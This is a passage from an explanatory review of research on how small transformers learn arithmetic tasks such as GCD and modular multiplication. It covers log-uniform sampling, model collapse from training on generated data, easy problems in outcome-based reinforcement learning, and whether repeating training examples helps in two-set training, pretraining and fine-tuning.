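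Models trained on uniform operands reached 13% accuracy, and those trained on log-uniform operands reached 80%. Also balancing the remainders in the training data raised accuracy to 28% with uniform operands but left it at 79% with log-uniform ones. Small operands therefore helped much as they had with the GCD. Africa and colleagues explain this gain differently from Charton. They think log-uniform operands correct an imbalance in the remainders, which are mostly small when operands are uniform.

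Their best model also learned related problems together, as the GCD models do. Between epochs 1725 and 1750, its accuracy for c = 23, 46, 69 and 92, the multiples of 23 up to 100, rose from about 20% to 100%. Multiples of 31, 39 and 47 showed a similar effect. This suggests that the model had learned something the multiples have in common, but the researchers found no clear grouping by multiples in its internal representations of these numbers.

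### Training on another model's answers

In 2024 Charton and others used the GCD task to study model collapse, the decline in performance that can follow when models train on other models' output. This was a concern because AI-written text was spreading across the web. In *A Tale of Tails*, Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024) trained new models on the answers, including the wrong ones, of GCD models that had trained on about 300 million correct examples.

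At first, models learned faster from generated answers than from correct ones. In base 1000, a new model correctly predicted 22 GCDs after 60 million generated examples, while one trained on correct answers predicted 13. Dohmatob and colleagues think this is because the generating model had removed the hard cases. But the generating model could itself predict only those 22 GCDs. After a billion examples, the new model still predicted 22, while the model trained on correct answers predicted 33. A GCD that the generating model never outputs is missing from the new model's training data, however many examples there are.

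Mixing in correct answers allowed some models to get past this limit, after a delay. When half the data was generated, 2 of 10 base-1000 models got past it. When 73% was generated, no model did in any of the three bases tested. However, the researchers stopped most runs at about 3 billion examples, and some might have succeeded later.

*Beyond Model Collapse* (Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up with matrix eigenvalues, found that filtering generated data is another remedy. The researchers trained a model on 200,000 correct examples and had it label up to 10 million new matrices. A second model trained on all these labels did worse than the first, but accuracy nearly doubled when the researchers kept only the labels within 1% of the true eigenvalues. Such a filter is easy to build for eigenvalues, which a computer can calculate accurately enough, but much harder to build for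 most text. When the researchers had the language model Llama 2 write news summaries, using the stronger Llama 3 to choose the best ones for further training worked about as well as choosing at random.

### Simple examples in language models

Charton suggested in the GCD paper that log-uniform sampling might also help when fine-tuning large language models on arithmetic. The closest evidence comes from a different kind of training, outcome-based reinforcement learning, in which a model writes out its reasoning and earns a reward if the final answer is right, without seeing the correct steps. Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues asked in *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (2026) whether simple problems help a model trained this way to solve hard ones.

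They first studied a very simplified transformer that has to follow a chain of links to its end. They proved that it learns to follow long chains if enough of the training chains are short. If all of them are long, the model stays almost unchanged, even after training for a time that grows exponentially with chain length. An untrained model will almost certainly take a wrong step somewhere on a long chain. After that, it is about as likely to finish at the wrong end as the right one, so the reward gives almost no information about which steps were good.

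The researchers then gave real language models systems of equations to solve, and measured difficulty by the amount of reasoning needed. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small general-purpose language model, in several ways and tested it on problems of difficulty 15. Training only on problems of that difficulty gave 52.9% accuracy. An even mix of difficulties from 1 to 15 gave 96.2%, and a mix from 1 to 10 still gave 91.6%, although it included no problems as hard as the test. A model pretrained only on synthetic problems of this type improved from 43% to 85% on problems of difficulty 20 when its training included simpler ones.

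In a further experiment, Ran-Milo and colleagues kept the number of difficulty levels and the share of the hardest problems fixed. Including simple problems still helped substantially, so variety alone does not explain the gain. Training on very simple problems alone failed.

These results support the idea that the best training problems may be easier than the ones a model will face, but they do not replicate Charton's result. His models are given the correct answer to every training problem, however hard, so their training doesn't have the shortage of useful rewards that makes simple problems necessary in the proof. "Simple" also refers to few steps of reasoning in the proof, but to small numbers in Charton's experiments. A direct test would be to fine-tune the same language model on correct answers to arithmetic problems, once with uniform operands and once with log-uniform ones, and compare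 the two versions' accuracy on large numbers.

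## Does repeating training examples help?

In October 2024, Charton and Kempe tested on three mathematical tasks whether models learn best when they see each training example only once. For the same amount of training, their small transformers often learned more from fewer examples, repeated more often. Repetition had seemed unnecessary for tasks such as GCD, because a computer can generate as many problems as a model could ever process. One would expect a new problem to teach at least as much as an old one, and a model may memorise problems it sees repeatedly. Developers followed similar reasoning with text and trained most early large language models on a single pass through their data, according to *Train Smarter, Not Longer* (2026).

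Charton and Kempe distinguish the training budget, which is the total number of examples a model processes, including repeats, from the data budget, which is the number of distinct examples available. With a training budget of 600 million and a data budget of 100 million, the model processes each example six times on average. The compute needed for training depends on the training budget, so they held the training budget fixed and varied the data budget.

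### Fewer examples, more often

On the GCD task, all models trained on one billion examples in total. Those that trained on 25 million different pairs, using each about 40 times, got 62 of the 100 GCDs right. Those that never processed the same pair twice got 27.

The next task was multiplication modulo 67, which means multiplying two integers and finding the remainder after division by 67. For example, 12 × 34 is 408, which leaves 6. Accuracy plateaus just above 50% and then, in some runs, jumps to nearly 100%. Charton and Kempe therefore trained many models that differed only in their random starting weights, and counted how many reached 99% accuracy. With a training budget of 600 million examples, counting repeats, 7 of 25 models succeeded on 50 million distinct examples, and none of 30 succeeded on unlimited data.

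On the third task, the eigenvalues of 10×10 matrices, 4 of 30 models with small data budgets succeeded, and none did on single-use data.

Repetition has a limit, because a model trained on too few examples overfits, meaning its loss keeps falling on those examples but starts to rise on new ones. Charton and Kempe followed ten models trained on the same 200,000 5×5 matrices. After about ten passes, the loss on new matrices stopped improving in all ten. Six then began to overfit, and their accuracy stayed at about 2%. In the other four, the loss dropped again before they overfit, and their accuracy rose above 95%. By the time these four overfit, they had learned the task, and their accuracy fell only slightly or not at all.

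### Two-set training

Charton and Kempe proposed two-set training to combine the repetition of a small data set with the protection against overfitting that a large one gives. They pick S of the N distinct examples at random to form a small set. Each training example comes from the small set with probability p and from the rest with probability 1 − p. Over a training budget of T examples, the model processes each example in the small set pT/S times on average, and each of the others (1 − p)T/(N − S) times.

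Their best GCD result with 100 million distinct pairs used S = 50,000, p = 0.25 and T = 600 million. A quarter of the training budget is 150 million examples, so each of the 50,000 pairs comes up 3,000 times. The other pairs make up the remaining 450 million examples, so each comes up about 4.5 times. These models got 69 GCDs right on average, compared with 27 for models that sampled all 100 million pairs equally.

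| Task and measure | Distinct examples | One set | Two sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct GCDs | 100 million | 27 | 69 |
| Correct GCDs | Unlimited | 25 | 67 |
| Multiplication modulo 67, models reaching 99% | 25 million | 6 of 25 | 5 of 10 |
| Multiplication modulo 67, models reaching 99% | 50 million | 7 of 25 | 5 of 10 |
| Multiplication modulo 67, models reaching 99% | 100 million | 0 of 30 | 14 of 26 |
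| Multiplication modulo 67, models reaching 99% | Unlimited | 0 of 30 | 15 of 26 |
| Eigenvalues of 10×10 matrices, models reaching 60% | Unlimited | 0 of 5 | 9 of 105 |

The GCD gains are large, but some of the other rows are weaker evidence than they look. The multiplication figures come from the best of several choices of S and p. With 100 million examples this hardly matters, since all six choices produced some successful models and one-set training produced none. With 25 million, three of the five choices did worse than one-set training. The eigenvalue row is weaker still. If every run had a 9% chance of success, five runs would all fail about 64% of the time, so five failures are weak evidence that the second set helped. The 9% rate is also no higher than the 4 in 30 from plain repetition.

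With smaller data budgets, two-set training on the GCD mostly saves time. One-set models nearly caught up with two-set models after 400 million training examples with a budget of 10 million pairs, 600 million with 25 million pairs, and one billion with 50 million pairs.

Charton and Kempe tested whether a well-chosen small set works better than a random one. They tried pairs of small numbers, pairs with common GCDs, pairs with rare GCDs and the log-uniform sampling that had helped in Charton's earlier experiments. With S = 50,000 and p = 0.25, none of these beat the random set. The best hand-picked set, 500,000 pairs with log-uniform operands and outcomes, led to 72.6 correct GCDs, compared with 69.4 for the random set. Charton and Kempe conclude that choosing the examples has at best a marginal effect. That is fair for the final scores but less so for speed, since the fastest model with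 this hand-picked set reached 60 GCDs after 88 million examples, while the fastest with a random set needed 373 million.

Mixing the two sets within each batch was essential. Normally each batch of 64 examples contains some from both sets. When Charton and Kempe filled each batch from one set only, keeping the overall proportions the same, the GCD models never got more than 15 GCDs right and the multiplication models stayed at about 4% accuracy.

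### Why would repetition help?

Charton and Kempe suggest that the benefit comes from processing exactly the same example several times, whatever the example is. They leave open how a transformer could treat an example it has processed before ("déjà vu") differently from one it has not ("jamais vu"). In the GCD experiment, a given pair from the small set comes up once in every 200,000 examples, in a batch with 63 others, and nothing marks it as a repeat.

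Grokking and curriculum learning don't settle why repetition helps. In grokking, a model fits a small training set early and starts to answer new questions correctly only much later. But in the runs on 5×5 matrices, models that overfitted before learning the task never went on to learn it. Grokking also depends on the optimiser, the algorithm that adjusts the weights, while repetition helped on the GCD under all four optimiser settings that Charton and Kempe tried. Curriculum learning doesn't apply because the repeated examples are random and appear throughout training.

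Liu, Goel and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Less Data, Faster Training* that repetition helps because of chance imbalances in small samples, an explanation that doesn't require the model to recognise repeated examples. A random sample is rarely perfectly balanced, just as 100 tosses of a fair coin rarely give exactly 50 heads. When a model trains repeatedly on one small sample, the same imbalance pushes its weights in the same direction each time. With fresh examples, the imbalances differ from batch to batch and tend to cancel.

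This push can help even though it is unrelated to the task. In a network with two layers, the updates to the first layer are proportional to the weights in the second. Those weights start out very small, so the first layer learns slowly until they grow. Training on a small sample makes them grow sooner. For a simplified network, Liu and colleagues proved that the number of steps needed is at most about (Nd)^¼, ignoring logarithmic factors, where N is the size of the first sample and d is the number of inputs. Making the sample 16 times smaller halves this bound, provided that N stays between d and d² and that training later switches to the full data.

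Their main test was a puzzle called sparse parity. The input is 20 numbers, each 1 or −1, and the answer is the product of six of them, but the model has to discover which six. There are about a million possible inputs. Liu and colleagues trained one network on all of them and another on a random 16,384, and each network used its whole training set at every step. The network with the smaller set needed 1,500 steps, while the other needed more than 2,000, and each step on the smaller set took 1/64 as much computation. Since both networks processed each of their examples once per step, the number of repeats can't explain the difference.

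They tested the explanation directly. Networks trained first on a small set with random answers, and then on correct ones, learned about as fast as networks given correct answers from the start. Training first on random answers also helped a transformer learn modular addition. When the researchers instead adjusted the starting size of the weights, or the learning rate (the size of the updates), separately for different layers, the advantage of small data sets shrank and sometimes disappeared.

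These results challenge the idea that the model benefits from training on a particular example again. If random answers help as much as correct ones, the benefit can't come from memorising solutions. The explanation also fits another finding: any small sample has some imbalance, so hand-picking the small set makes little difference to the final score.

Sampling bias doesn't yet explain two-set training. Liu and colleagues trained on a small set first and a larger one afterwards, which they call similar to Charton and Kempe's method. But two-set training uses both sets throughout, and keeping them in separate batches ruins the effect. Sampling bias doesn't obviously predict that, since a few separate batches give roughly the same average push as a few mixed ones. Liu and colleagues also didn't test the GCD, modular multiplication or eigenvalues. One could test the explanation on these tasks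 by giving Charton's models a small set of pairs with random answers, or by tuning each layer's learning rate on single-use data and checking whether the gap with repeated data closes.

Zucchet, D'Angelo and colleagues (2025), in *The emergence of sparse attention*, propose another mechanism. They studied a task in which only one position in a long sequence matters, and the model must learn both where to look and what to do with the item there. If one item comes up often, the model learns to handle it early. This strengthens the signal for attending to the right position, which speeds up learning for the other items. In their formula for a simplified model, with items that are lists of 64 numbers, putting the same item in a quarter of the sequences roughly halves the initial plateau. The advantage is temporary, and in realistic models the repetition can cause overfitting. Repeating one item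 in a quarter of all sequences is also very different from Charton and Kempe's setup, which repeats 50,000 pairs that each make up a tiny fraction of the training data.

### Repetition in pretraining

A large language model is first pretrained on a huge body of general text, then usually fine-tuned on a smaller set of selected examples. Charton and Kempe believed that the effect was already at work in pretraining, because web text is full of quotations, copied passages and duplicated code. They thought two-set training might help in fine-tuning, where the data repeats less.

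In earlier work on pretraining, Danny Hernandez and colleagues found in 2022 that repeating a small part of the training text made language models worse, especially at intermediate numbers of repeats. In 2023 Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues repeated the whole text instead and found that about four passes worked almost as well as fresh text. According to the summary of their results in *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (2026), more passes continued to help up to roughly 16, and the gains ended at 40.

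The pretraining experiment closest to two-set training supports the view that repetition is harmful. In *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models*, Chudnovsky, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) took 90% of the training text from documents used once and 10% from a small repeated pool, and mixed the two at random. This is two-set training with p = 0.1. They kept the amount of training fixed and varied only the size of the pool, and so the number of repeats. Loss on new text was highest at intermediate numbers of repeats, about 155 for their largest model (344 million weights). With that many repeats, the model did only as well as one trained without repetition using two-thirds of the computation. Most duplicates had already been removed from the text, so existing duplication can't explain the harm.

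Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, measured the value of repeats more finely. In a second pass over the data, a token was worth 0.87 to 1.02 fresh tokens. The average value of repeated tokens fell to half that of fresh ones after four or five passes when models trained on up to 20 tokens per weight, and after about ten passes at 300 tokens per weight. They also found that concentrating the same number of repeats on fewer samples increases the loss, the opposite of what happened with the GCD.

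Developers do repeat some text on purpose. *Train Smarter, Not Longer* notes that OLMo 3's developers allowed up to 4 to 7 passes over some kinds of text, and that Phi-4's reported gains from as many as 12 passes over synthetic data. Li, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Domain Data Repetition in LLM Pretraining*, found that about five passes over mathematical text worked best, with fewer for code, Wikipedia and medical text. But each repeat replaced general web text in their experiments, so the model also got more mathematics. This shows that repeated mathematics can be better than fresh web pages when mathematics is scarce. Charton and Kempe found that repeated mathematics was better than new mathematics on their tasks, which these experiments don't show.

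The results probably differ because every GCD problem follows the same rule, so a small sample contains most of what there is to learn. Web text contains millions of unrelated facts, and a model that trains on fewer documents misses some of those facts. Liu and colleagues likewise don't expect the speed-up to appear in much ordinary text, and think structured tasks such as formal reasoning are more promising. The pretraining studies also measure average loss, which could hide a gain in one skill.

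### Repetition in fine-tuning

Fine-tuning on worked solutions is closer to Charton's tasks, and repetition can help it a great deal. In *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Kopiczko, Vaze and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three pretrained models on long chains of reasoning written by other models. Every run in the table had 51,200 updates, each on one example. The scores are average percentages of correct answers on two years of AIME, an American mathematics competition, and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

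| Passes | Distinct examples | Olmo3-7B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51,200 | 17.2 | 15.0 | 8.4 |
| 4 | 12,800 | 27.6 | 25.4 | 21.8 |
| 8 | 6,400 | 36.5 | 33.4 | 29.1 |
| 16 | 3,200 | 38.5 | 37.6 | 25.7 |
| 32 | 1,600 | 38.8 | 36.2 | 22.9 |
| 128 | 400 | 38.4 | 30.4 | 12.4 |

If anything, the comparison favours the single pass, because Kopiczko and colleagues chose the learning rate that worked best for it. Accuracy stopped improving around when the models could predict nearly every token of their training examples. By then, loss on held-out solutions had been rising for some time, which would normally count as overfitting.

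Part of the gain came from models learning to finish their answers within the length limit. After a single pass, models completed only 24% of their answers, so they could get at most 24% right. After 32 passes, they completed about 89%. Training on solutions with wrong final answers also worked about as well as training on correct ones. This resembles Liu and colleagues' result with random answers, but failed solutions, unlike random answers, still contain a lot of sensible reasoning. Kopiczko and colleagues suggest that repetition may bring out abilities the model already has, and they leave the mechanism as an open problem.

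Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, found the same pattern in a larger model, Qwen3-14B. With the same number of updates, eight passes over about 2,500 examples gave 61.7% on AIME 2024, while one pass over about 20,000 gave 48.0%. Eight passes over all 20,000 gave 66.0%, so new examples still helped once they were repeated enough, though this run took eight times as much training.

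So Charton and Kempe were right that some fine-tuning would benefit from repetition, but these experiments repeat the whole data set and don't test two-set training. The benefit also doesn't extend to all fine-tuning. For ordinary tasks such as customer support, *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) recommends fresh examples rather than more passes through the same data. Held-out loss was lowest after about two passes, and in one case a model's score for following instructions fell from 0.73 after two passes to 0.34 after eight.

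Repetition can also cause harm that appears only after further training. Sheikh (2026), in *Fine Until Fine-Tuned Further*, fine-tuned copies of a Qwen model on its own correct solutions to mathematics problems. One copy trained on 579 solutions about eight times each and another on 4,480 solutions once, and both then solved about 95% of the test problems. Sheikh next trained both on everyday instructions unrelated to mathematics. The copy with repeated solutions fell to 86.0%, while the other stayed at 94.8%. A third copy, which saw the same 579 problems equally often but with a new solution each time, scored 95.0%. The harm therefore came from repeating the exact text, which Charton and Kempe think helps. Sheikh prevented the drop by starting a new adapter (a small set of added weights) for the later training instead of continuing to train the same one.

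All of these copies could already solve such problems before fine-tuning. When Sheikh tried an artificial skill that the original model lacked, repetition mainly made the model learn less. That case is closer to Charton and Kempe's, whose models also lack the skill at first because they start with random weights, but the result was the opposite of theirs.
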